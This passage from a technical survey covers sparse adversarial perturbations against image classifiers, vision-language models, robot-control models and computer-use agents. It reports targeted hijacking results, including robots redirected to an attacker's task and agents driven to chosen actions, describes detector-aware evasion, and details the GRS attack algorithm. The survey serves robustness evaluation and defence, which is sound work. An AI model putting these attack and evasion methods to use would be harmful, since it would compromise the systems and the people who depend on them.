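| CLIP-style encoder | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under XSPA | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 30.00% | 67.00 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 40.67% | 52.33 |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 60.67% | 37.33 |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 63.71% | 34.29 |

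EVA-CLIP's misclassification rate of 36.29% under attack can't come from 300 pictures, since 108 errors would give 36% and 109 would give 36.33%. Some pictures must be missing from that test or counted differently. The rates also depend on which pictures are used. On a larger set of 1,000 COCO pictures, OpenAI CLIP's rate under attack was 79.01%, up from 59.33% on the original 300, while EVA-CLIP's fell to 29.40%.

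For captions and answers, GPT-4 judged the replies of six open vision-language models.

| Model | Caption consistency, clean | Caption consistency, XSPA | Correct answers, clean | Correct answers, XSPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 78.60 | 46.40 | 68.00% | 47.45% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 72.10 | 44.20 | 64.00% | 48.87% |
| OpenFlamingo | 70.20 | 11.60 | 45.00% | 14.29% |
| BLIP-2 with ViT-L | 75.10 | 21.90 | 63.00% | 18.75% |
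| BLIP-2 | 74.96 | 59.00 | 54.00% | 19.78% |
| InstructBLIP | 76.50 | 40.90 | 68.00% | 44.67% |

The evaluation set again has 300 pictures, but Hu and colleagues don't say how many questions the answer rates are based on, and most of those rates aren't consistent with a sample of 300.

The answer scores are more trustworthy than the caption scores. When GPT-4 and the smaller GPT-4o-mini judged the same 60 replies per task, they agreed on 93.3% of the answers. Their caption scores correlated at only 0.58, and GPT-4's were 3.3 points higher on a 30-point scale. No humans rated the replies. Hu and colleagues therefore treat the caption results as secondary evidence.

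A low score shows only that the reply got worse. *Forbid Your Attention* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) limits the magnitude of its changes to the picture and confines them to edges and outlines. Its attack is also designed to cause any wrong response rather than a particular one, so its results have the same limitation.

### Chosen classes, captions and answers

The appendix to *XSPA* contains the targeted tests. The first measures whether an attack makes the CLIP encoder that supplied the gradients assign a chosen class. It also compares changing pixels in an X shape with changing pixels free of that constraint, namely the 1,532 where the loss gradient on the clean picture is largest. Both attacks had the same 64-level limit and ran three times on each of the 300 pictures.

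| Support | Chosen class | Any wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| X | 751 of 900 (83.44%) | 781 of 900 (86.78%) |
| Pixels with the largest gradients | 850 of 900 (94.44%) | 853 of 900 (94.78%) |

The gradient-chosen pixels produce the chosen class 11 percentage points more often than the X does (95% confidence interval 7.8 to 14.4). Hu and colleagues conclude that the X is a way to test models under a fixed shape but does not make the attack stronger. Letting the attack choose the pixels is therefore a better test of what changing 1,532 pixels can do.

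In the second test, Hu and colleagues checked whether one altered picture can also produce a chosen caption and chosen answers. They planned 380 targeted questions on 224 of the 300 pictures. They left out 10 of those pictures because the clean caption already mentioned the target or the model already gave the target answers. They report results per picture for the remaining 214, so there is no success rate for the 380 questions. BLIP-2 wrote the captions and LLaVA-1.6 answered the questions.

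| Outcome | X | Pixels with the largest gradients |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP assigns the chosen class | 177 of 214 (82.7%) | 203 of 214 (94.9%) |
| Caption mentions the chosen category | 0 of 214 | 0 of 214 |
| At least one chosen answer | 9 of 214 (4.2%) | 8 of 214 (3.7%) |
| All chosen answers for the picture | 3 of 214 (1.4%) | 3 of 214 (1.4%) |

Changing 1% of the pixels by up to 64 levels almost always controlled CLIP's class but almost never controlled the text written by BLIP-2 or LLaVA-1.6. No caption attack succeeded in 214 pictures, so the true success rate for captions is probably below about 1.4%. But the attack did not use gradients from BLIP-2 or LLaVA-1.6. As with transfer between classifiers, its failure is only weak evidence that a captioning model would resist an attack that used the model's own gradients.

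Parekh (2026), in *CaptionFool*, ran such an attack on BLIP, an earlier captioning model. The attack applies one perturbation to every picture, changing seven patches of 16 by 16 pixels, or 1,792 pixels, about as many as the X. Across eleven inoffensive target words, the chosen word appeared in the captions of 94% of 50 unseen COCO pictures on average. The method it adapts doesn't limit how much each pixel changes, so these results also concern large changes.

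The criterion is also looser than the paper's phrase "arbitrary target captions" suggests. In one example the target is "bottle" and the caption is "a person on a motorcycle with a bottle", which keeps a scene the attacker did not choose. Parekh also scattered the changes over single pixels, which took 30,000 pixels, a fifth of the picture, to reach 76% for "balloon" and 40,000 to reach 98%. Grouping the changes into a few patches was far more efficient, as it was against sparsely trained classifiers.

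### Targeted control with every pixel available

Small changes to a picture can make a vision-language model give a description the attacker chose, if the attacker can change the whole picture and has access to the model's gradients. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) tested this on Qwen3-VL, an open model, in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*. Their attack, TokRA, makes the tokens of the altered picture resemble those of a target picture, block by block.

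The researchers ask the model each question about the altered picture in a separate conversation, so that no answer can influence the next. Replacement counts as complete if the model names the target as the main object, confirms that the target is present and denies that the original object is. Another language model judges the replies, and the researchers did not check its judgements against human ones. The table gives the rates for 469 pairs of COCO pictures.

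| ε in levels | Model confirms the target | Complete replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.0% | 8.7% |
| 4 | 80.6% | 38.2% |
| 8 | 98.3% | 64.4% |

At 4 levels, asking only whether the target is present gives twice the success rate of the full criterion. In the additional cases, the model confirms the target but also reports the original object, or names something else as the main object. The model's descriptions often blend the two pictures. In one, the tabby cat from the target picture lies on the sunlit stone steps from the original. This example still counts as a complete replacement because the questions cover only the objects.

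The result depends on the attack's objective as well as on ε. When Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar instead optimised the picture to make the model output the target's name, complete replacement levelled off at about 24%, even with ε raised to 16 levels. The attack did well on the question it was optimised for but poorly at removing the original object. TokRA reached 33.0% on Qwen2.5-VL with ε at 4 levels but did not converge on LLaVA-1.5 within the 500 steps allowed.

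Video needed even smaller changes than still pictures. With changes of 1 level, TokRA achieved complete replacement on 35.9% of 128 video pairs. The videos came from a different collection, which may partly explain the gap. The attack also altered exactly the frames that the model would sample, and the video was not re-encoded afterwards.

The number of pixels changed may not fully explain the gap between TokRA's 38.2% and XSPA's zero captions, because TokRA also had the gradients of the model it was tested on and optimised a whole description. Running TokRA with a position limit would show how often it still succeeds when it can change only a few thousand channel values, but neither paper includes that experiment.

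### A failed robot task is not a chosen action

A vision-language-action model controls a robot. It receives a camera picture and an instruction such as "pick up the carrot", and produces the arm's next movement instead of a sentence. After the robot moves, the camera takes another picture and the cycle repeats.

In *ADVLA*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025) attacked OpenVLA, an open robot-control model, in simulation. Their perturbation changes each channel value by at most 4 levels. The sparse version updates only the 10% of patches that receive the most attention in the encoder, which is about 25 of 256 patches, or some 14,700 channel values in a 224-by-224 picture. The attack computes a new perturbation for every camera picture, using the gradients of the encoder and the network that converts its tokens.

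The untargeted objective makes the tokens as different as possible from those of the clean picture. The failure rate is the share of trials in which the robot doesn't finish its task in time, averaged over four sets of 500 trials. It was 23.5% without an attack, 91.4% with four steps of the sparse attack, and 100% with six steps. At 2 levels it was only 39.1%.

The perturbations may not have met both limits. The published algorithm starts with random noise over the whole picture, and the mask restricts only the later updates, so nearly every pixel changes unless the code removes that noise. The formulas also clip each step to 4 levels but set no clear limit on the sum of the steps, so six steps of 1 level could exceed the limit. The four-step result is therefore safer to cite. Surprisingly, the version that could update every patch did no better, at 90.7%. Either the model's sensitivity is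 concentrated in the few patches the mask selects, or the mask was less restrictive in practice than the paper describes.

Even if both limits held, these failures would not be targeted responses. A robot can fail by missing the object, dropping it, moving the wrong way or running out of time, so almost any sufficiently wrong sequence of movements causes failure. To carry out a different task, it has to get a long series of movements right. Random noise could therefore make a robot fail, but it would be very unlikely to make it complete a particular different task. The table compares ADVLA with two attacks that aim for a chosen outcome.

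| Attack | Where it may change the picture | ε in levels | Success criterion | Success | With random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADVLA, four steps | 10% of patches | 4 | robot fails its task | 91.4% | 25.2% |
| FreezeVLA on OpenVLA | everywhere | 4 | model gives the "do nothing" output | 95.4% | 8.3% |
| TRACO | everywhere | 8 | robot completes the attacker's task | 85.2% | 0.1% |
| TRACO, patch | one patch, about 3.5% of the picture | none | robot completes the attacker's task | 53.5% | 0.0% |

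*FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that aims for one fixed output, which makes the robot stop. Under the same perturbation limit, the attack succeeded 73.3% of the time on SpatialVLA and 59.8% on π0. It almost never worked on SpatialVLA when the perturbation was limited to 1 level.

TRACO, the attack in *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026), has a harder goal. It succeeds only if the robot completes a second task while its instruction still names the first. TRACO's success rates in the table are averages over five models, on the scene layouts used to compute the perturbation. On new layouts, the rates fell to 75.9% for changes across the whole image and 50.6% for the patch. With a printed patch on a wall, a real robot arm picked up the object the attacker chose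 in 8 of 15 trials.

Both attacks show that small changes can produce a chosen robot behaviour when they are allowed to cover the whole picture. TRACO's patch shows that changes confined to a small area can also do so when they are allowed to be large. None of these studies measured a chosen action when the changes had to be both small in magnitude and confined to a small area.

Attacks on agents that operate a computer can likewise produce the chosen output without the intended effect. In 600 tests on open models in *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), attacks produced the chosen text in 84.5% of cases, an action that the agent's software accepted in 47.0%, and the intended effect on the computer in 20.3%.

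### Commercial models

The attacks described so far in this section all ran on open models. Targeted tests on commercial models rely on transfer, and the available measurements come from attacks limited only in magnitude. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) used 100 pairs of pictures and reports average success rates on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash of 4.0% at 4 levels, 28.3% at 8 and 60.0% at 16. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) tested attacks meant to make models mistake one person for another. It also reports almost no targeted success at 4 levels on any model tested, including Gemini 3.1 Pro.

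These low rates at 4 levels may reflect the difficulty of transfer more than the models' robustness, since TokRA replaced the whole description for over a third of pictures at that limit when it had access to gradients. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows selected examples in which newer versions (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) describe the target instead of the original picture, but these examples don't give a success rate.

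None of these studies reports how often a commercial model gives the attacker's chosen answer or description when a perturbation can change only a few positions by a few levels each. XSPA, the closest test of sparse changes, used older open models and allowed changes of up to 64 levels. Query attacks on commercial models have also not been tested under both limits at once.

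## Checking whether a failed attack means a robust model

A failed attack doesn't by itself show that a model is robust, because a better search might have found a perturbation within the limits. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and sometimes a very loose one. In *Towards Efficient Training and Evaluation of Robust Models*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2024) attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier adversarially trained with an ℓ1 limit. The classifier got 76.2% of clean images right. Every attack could change 20 whole pixels by any amount. Robust accuracy was 60.8% under SparseFool, 50.0% under SAIF, 37.1% under projected gradient descent with a position limit, and 16.8% under the strongest combination of attacks.

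SAIF has the highest targeted success rates under joint limits at small k, but on four ℓ∞-trained models it left 38.5% to 42.7% robust accuracy, while the combination left 5.3% to 6.7%. If SAIF fails on a similar model, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model is robust.

A tester who records a low success rate should work through these checks in order:

1. Run the attack for more steps and from several random starts, until the success rate stops rising.
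2. Loosen k and ε. The rate should never fall, and it should approach 100% once both limits are gone. If it doesn't, the attack is missing solutions or has a bug.
3. Add a second gradient attack that chooses positions differently.
4. Add an attack that doesn't need gradients, and count an input as robust only if every attack fails on it.
5. Look for a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation within the limits succeeds.

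The number of iterations can determine which attack looks stronger. Zhong and colleagues found that their gradient attack far outperformed Sparse-RS, the random-swap attack, below about 1,000 iterations, but Sparse-RS was still improving at 10,000.

### Sparse-PGD and sparse-AutoAttack

Sparse-PGD, the attack used in sAT and sTRADES training, changes the k pixels with the highest scores. Each pixel is either selected or not, so the selection step has no useful gradient. The attack therefore updates the scores as if selection were a smooth S-shaped function of each pixel's score. For each pixel, it multiplies the loss gradient by the stored colour change, sums over the three channels, and multiplies the result by the slope of the S-curve. A pixel's score rises if its stored change would increase the loss.

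Zhong and colleagues measured what each part of the attack contributes on the ℓ1-trained classifier. Projected gradient descent with a position limit and no restarts left 49.4% robust accuracy. Splitting the perturbation into a mask and a set of colour changes weakened the attack, raising robust accuracy to 58.0%. Adding the continuous scores lowered it to 33.9%, and drawing new scores whenever the mask got stuck lowered it to 18.1%. From the first attack to the last, apparent robustness fell by almost two thirds with no change to the model or the limits.

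Sparse-AutoAttack combines the two versions of Sparse-PGD with Sparse-RS and runs each for up to 10,000 iterations. The version that updates colour changes at every pixel goes first, and Sparse-RS goes last. Each attack runs only on the pictures that the earlier ones failed to break. All three are untargeted because Zhong and Liu found that one long untargeted run caused more errors than targeted runs with the same total number of gradient computations. That reasoning doesn't help a tester who needs the model to output one particular label.

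### When the gradient misleads

The sTRADES model shows why the ensemble needs Sparse-RS. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (November 2026) reports that the model classifies about 90% of clean pictures correctly. At k = 20, its robust accuracy is 80.5% under the better of the two Sparse-PGD runs and 61.4% under Sparse-RS. Someone who ran only Sparse-PGD would therefore conclude that about one in ten correctly classified pictures is vulnerable, when Sparse-RS breaks nearly one in three.

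This is gradient masking, where the model's gradients mislead the attack even though successful perturbations exist. It could arise here because sTRADES trains the model against Sparse-PGD itself, but masking also affects models without sparse training. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, Sparse-RS beat both Sparse-PGD runs on all four ℓ∞-trained models but did worse than the better Sparse-PGD run on all four ℓ2-trained models.

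Zhong and colleagues attribute the failure to the position limit. The set of allowed perturbations isn't convex, so returning to it after a gradient step can move the perturbation in a very different direction from the gradient. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* instead attributes the failure to accepting every step, even one that makes the perturbation worse, and bases a new attack on that explanation.

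### How far to trust a gradient for one pixel

The study treats every sparse attack as a local search, with a way of proposing changes and a rule for accepting them. Sparse-PGD uses the gradient to propose changes and accepts all of them, while Sparse-RS proposes random changes and accepts only improvements. The new attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), combines Sparse-PGD's gradient-based proposals with Sparse-RS's acceptance rule.

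A gradient describes small changes, but recolouring a pixel can move each channel across its whole range. Let m be the margin, gᵢ its gradient at pixel i, v the change to that pixel, and C the number of channels. If the rest of the picture stays fixed, the true change in the margin, Δm, satisfies

|Δm − ⟨gᵢ, v⟩| ≤ λᵢC/2,

where ⟨gᵢ, v⟩ is the change the gradient predicts and λᵢ is the fastest rate at which the gradient itself can change as the pixel changes. The proof follows the pixel from its old colour to its new one. After a fraction t of the way, the gradient has drifted by at most λᵢt‖v‖, where ‖v‖ is the straight-line size of the change. Adding up this drift over the whole path gives an error of at most λᵢ‖v‖²/2. On the 0-to-1 scale no channel moves by more than 1, so ‖v‖² is at most C.

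For a colour picture the error can reach 1.5λᵢ, so an improvement is guaranteed only if the gradient predicts a fall larger than that. This bound needs a smoothness assumption like the one behind SAIF's convergence guarantee. The study measures the gradient's reliability directly rather than estimating λᵢ, by stopping searches partway and comparing predicted changes in the margin with true ones.

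The gradient predicted the changes poorly. The correlation between predicted and true changes was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine publicly available robust CIFAR-10 models, −0.21 to 0.04 on five ImageNet models, and −0.13 on sTRADES. The gradient was more useful for choosing a pixel's colour and for ranking pixels already in the perturbation. On the nine CIFAR-10 models, its signs gave the best of the eight extreme colours for a pixel in 26% to 36% of cases, compared with 12.5% by chance. On the four robust ImageNet models, it ranked the pixels already in the perturbation fairly well by how much they contributed (rank correlation 0.63 to 0.65), but ranked candidate pixels badly (0.06 to 0.12).

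### The search itself

GRS starts with k random pixels in random colours, then repeats these steps:

1. It predicts how far the margin would fall if each unchanged pixel took its best colour, and how much each changed pixel currently contributes.
2. It draws some pixels to add, favouring large predicted falls, and the same number to restore, favouring small contributions.
3. It gives each added pixel the extreme colour indicated by the signs of the gradient.
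4. It runs the network on the result and keeps the swap only if the true margin has fallen.
5. If it rejects the swap, it leaves those pixels out of later proposals until it accepts another one. It clears this list early if too few pixels remain.

The first swaps replace 80% of the k pixels, and the number shrinks as the search goes on.

In the second step, a pixel's chance of selection is proportional to exp(z/T), where z is its score in standard deviations above the average and T is a temperature. A pixel two standard deviations above average is 1.6 times as likely to enter the proposal as an average one when T = 4, and 7.4 times as likely when T = 1. GRS uses T = 4 for additions, where the ranking is unreliable, and T = 1 for removals.

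Following the ranking of additions too closely weakens the attack. On two robust ImageNet networks, the top 0.1% of candidates should have lowered the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 each, but adding them raised it by 0.02 to 0.05 on average. With T = 1 for additions, GRS failed to break 13.0% and 11.0% of the tuning images on two such networks, compared with 7.4% and 7.8% with T = 4.

A simplified model shows how much the acceptance rule matters. Suppose 50 of a picture's 1,024 pixels are helpful, the attacker can change 20, and success requires 10 helpful ones. If the gradient carries no information, a search that accepts every step succeeds about once in 70 million steps. A search that swaps single pixels at random and accepts only improvements needs about 300 steps, because it keeps each helpful pixel it finds.

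### What the gradient-guided search found

The table gives robust accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 after 10,000 iterations, where lower means a stronger attack. Ranges cover several models.

| Training | k (pixels) | Better Sparse-PGD run | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 5 | 8.7 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Clean images only | 10 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
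| ℓ∞, five models | 20 | 8.7–10.0 | 5.8–16.3 | 5.2–8.9 | 3.1–8.5 |
| ℓ2, four models | 20 | 5.8–15.4 | 10.9–18.2 | 4.7–13.7 | 6.4–11.8 |
| sAT | 20 | 75.0 | 35.2 | 35.2 | 34.8 |
| sTRADES | 20 | 80.5 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 58.0 |

The ImageNet tests used 1,000 images, each 224 by 224 pixels. All the networks except the standard one had ℓ∞ training. XCiT is a transformer, and the Salman and Wong models are named after their lead researchers.

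| Network | Better Sparse-PGD run, k = 50 | Sparse-RS, k = 50 | Sparse-AutoAttack, k = 50 | GRS, k = 50 | GRS, k = 20 | GRS, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 17.2 | 0.9 |
| ResNet-18 (Salman) | 5.3 | 6.5 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 10.5 | 1.3 |
| ResNet-50 (Salman) | 10.5 | 9.5 | 7.6 | 7.7 | 20.3 | 3.0 |
| ResNet-50 (Wong) | 10.6 | 9.3 | 7.6 | 6.7 | 16.9 | 3.4 |
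| XCiT-S12 | 30.5 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 | 44.6 | 14.5 |

The study's main tests are the 13 CIFAR-10 settings and the five ImageNet networks at k = 50. In 17 of these 18, GRS matched or beat the best single member of the ensemble, and either beat the whole ensemble or came within one point of it. Its lead over the ensemble was statistically significant in eight. The one clear loss was on an ℓ2-trained ResNet-18, where GRS left 6.4% and the ensemble 4.7%. GRS also needs less than half the ensemble's maximum computation per picture.

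The ablation supports the diagnosis, because GRS left 9.1 to 29.2 percentage points more inputs unbroken when it accepted every proposal. Robust accuracy rose from 3.3% to 27.3% on the standard ResNet-50 and from 58.0% to 87.2% on sTRADES, close to that model's clean accuracy. GRS swaps whole pixels and never has to project back onto the allowed set, so projection can't explain this failure. By comparison, an earlier version of the attack lost only 0.5 to 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 when it drew pixels uniformly, and 0.9 to 2.5 when it gave them random extreme colours. GRS beats Sparse-RS by 3.4 points on sTRADES even though the gradient ranks that model's pixels worse than chance, which remains unexplained.

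Even GRS misses many perturbations. Running the earlier version for 23,000 steps instead of 10,000 lowered robust accuracy on sTRADES from 58.0% to 55.3%. Two separate runs of 10,000 steps beat the single long run in 9 of the 13 CIFAR-10 settings while using slightly less computing time, so restarting is a good use of that time. Pooling GRS with the ensemble lowered XCiT's robust accuracy at k = 50 from 26.4% to 23.4%. Zhong and Liu's patch attack had already lowered robust accuracy on sTRADES to 46.7% within the same limit of 20 pixels.

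### Adapting the search to small changes and a chosen label

All these tests of GRS and sparse-AutoAttack are untargeted and don't limit the perturbation's magnitude. To run a targeted test that limits both sparsity and magnitude, a tester could replace the margin with the highest score of any other class minus the target's score, and keep each channel within ε of its original value. Nobody has published results for this version.

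The error bound suggests that gradients would be more reliable when the magnitude of changes is limited. If no channel can move by more than ε, the error is at most λᵢCε²/2. With ε at 10 levels, this bound is 650 times smaller than without a magnitude limit, while the predicted effect of a pixel is only about 25 times smaller, so the bound becomes much smaller relative to the effect. This fits Croce and Hein's finding that projected gradient descent beat their gradient-free attack when changes were small but lost to it when they were large. However, the bound covers one pixel at a time, and an attack with a small ε has to change many pixels, whose effects can interact. A tester should therefore still run a gradient-free attack with a large query budget.

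### Certificates from randomly hidden pixels

A certificate gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, obtain one by hiding most of the image. Their method keeps r randomly chosen pixels, marks the rest as missing, and uses a network to classify the image from what is left. It repeats this many times with new random pixels and returns the class predicted most often.

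An attacker can influence a vote only if the kept set includes an altered pixel. For a picture of d pixels of which ρ are altered, the probability of this is

Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, r) / C(d, r),

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. No class's share of the votes can change by more than Δ. If a class has a share above 0.5 + Δ on the clean picture, it keeps a majority however the attacker recolours the ρ pixels.

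Take a CIFAR-10 picture with 1,024 pixels, of which the method keeps 75, and let the attacker alter 5. The chance that the kept set misses all five is

(949/1024) × (948/1023) × (947/1022) × (946/1021) × (945/1020) ≈ 0.683,

so Δ is about 0.317. A class with more than 81.7% of the votes is safe. With one altered pixel, 57.3% would be enough. With nine the class needs 99.7%, and with ten even a unanimous vote gives no guarantee.

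Keeping fewer pixels allows larger certificates but makes the classifier less accurate, as *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks* (2023) also describes. On MNIST, Levine and Feizi's classifier was right about 97% of the time when it kept 45 pixels and about 32% of the time when it kept five.

The same bound can rule out a specific target class. The target can't overtake the original class if their shares of the votes differ by more than 2Δ, or 0.634 in this example. Suppose the original class has 70% of the votes, a second class has 25% and the target has 2%. The original class leads the target by 0.68, so no change to five pixels can produce the target, although the bound doesn't rule out a switch to the second class.

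These guarantees have three limits that affect how a tester can use them:

- They apply to the voting classifier, so they say nothing about an ordinary network that sees the whole picture.
- The tester estimates the vote shares by sampling, so each certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence.
- They cover changes of any size. Under joint limits they remain valid but are conservative, because they also guard against large changes that the attacker can't make.

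Levine and Feizi report median certificates of 8 pixels on MNIST and 16 on ImageNet. On MNIST, the attacks they tried needed a median of more than 31 pixels, far more than the method certifies. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) derives a tighter guarantee from the same voting scheme and extends it to certify that a label stays among the k most likely.

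*Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) also points out that the median captures only a small part of the curve of certified accuracy against perturbation size. A tester with a fixed k should report certified accuracy at that k. That figure would rarely be informative for the ImageNet attacks in earlier sections, since 2,000 channel values cover at least 667 pixels.

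### Exact verification

Exact verifiers try to prove that no allowed perturbation changes an ordinary network's answer. This is difficult because there are so many cases to check. For example, there are about 2.4 × 10¹² ways to choose 5 pixels from a 28-by-28 picture. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) introduced CoVerD, which groups pixels into larger sets so that every choice of k pixels lies inside at least one set. Proving one large set safe then settles many cases at once. With k = 2, the three sets {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} cover all six pairs of the pixels 1, 3, 7 and 8.

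The strongest recent results come from *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026). Its verifier divides the perturbations into groups, each defined by a set of pixels and a limit on how many changes may fall outside it. For each group, it computes a linear lower bound on the true margin and finds the bound's minimum within the group. If that minimum is above zero, the group is safe. Otherwise, the verifier splits the group into smaller ones. Once a group is down to k chosen pixels, an exact optimisation method either proves it safe or returns a successful perturbation.

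Deng and colleagues allowed up to 5 pixels to change by any amount. They verified 87.2% of their candidate cases on fully connected networks, in 75 seconds on average, and 85.9% on convolutional networks, in 151 seconds. The best earlier method verified 42.5% and 61.4%, respectively. The images came from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small grey images of clothing, plus ten from CIFAR-10. ImageNet classifiers and vision-language models are far beyond this scale.

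Limiting both the number of changed pixels and the size of each change should make verification easier. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks*, show that the lowest value of a linear function over all k-pixel perturbations is its value at the clean picture minus the sum of the k largest reductions that single pixels can make. Using this result sped up CoVerD by a factor of 1.24 to 7.07 on its hardest tests. The result holds for any range of allowed values at each pixel, so a tester could let each pixel change by at most ε, within valid pixel values. Smaller ranges give smaller reductions and therefore tighter bounds. To rule out one target, the verifier would need to bound only the original class's lead over that target. Both steps follow from the mathematics, but neither paper reports testing them.

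### Detecting altered inputs

A detector tries to flag attacks but leaves the classifier as vulnerable as before. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of incoming pictures with a reference set of clean ones, using the classifier's internal features. One statistic measures how widely the features spread across the batch, and another how they vary when the detector adds random noise to each picture. The threshold keeps false alarms to about 5% of clean batches.

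On CIFAR-10, USAD detected every batch of images altered by Sparse-PGD, with k set to 10, 20, 50 and 100 pixels. Zhou and colleagues state no magnitude limit for these attacks, and Sparse-PGD normally allows any change within the valid range. They report no test of changes that are both sparse and small. Their results for dense attacks suggest that magnitude matters. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, USAD detected 99.4% of batches altered by projected gradient descent when ε was 4 intensity levels, but only 21.7% when ε was 1.

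Zhou and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the detector, but only with dense changes of up to 4 levels. The attacker tries to fool the classifier while keeping the detector's statistic low. USAD still detected 81.8% of batches of 10 pictures and all batches of 30 or more. With the spread statistic alone, detection in batches of 10 fell from 100% to 18.6%. The iterative attacks ran for five steps, so the detector-aware attack may be weak. There are no results for a sparse attacker who knows the detector.

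Detection is also easier when every picture in a batch is altered, as in the sparse tests. When 80% of a batch of 50 was clean, USAD's detection rate for dense attacks at 4 levels fell to 35.0%. An attacker who sends one altered picture among many ordinary ones would be even harder to catch.

### What a report of success or failure must state

- What counts as a position, the value of k, and the share of the input it represents.
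- The value of ε in intensity levels, or the fact that there was none.
- Whether the attack kept to both limits throughout the search, and whether the final image, rounded to whole levels, still met them and still succeeded.
- The success criterion. For a targeted attack, this includes how the tester chose the targets. For a model that replies in text, it includes the questions and how closely the reply had to match.
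- The number of inputs, whether the model originally classified all of them correctly, and its clean accuracy.
- The model, its training, and any detector that the attack also had to evade.
- The attacker's access, and the number of steps, queries and random starts per input.
- The success rate of each attack and of all attacks combined.
- After a failure, how the success rate changed with more steps and looser limits, and what a gradient-free attack achieved.
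- For any certificate, which classifier it covers, how many positions and what size of change it allows, and whether it is exact or holds with a stated confidence.
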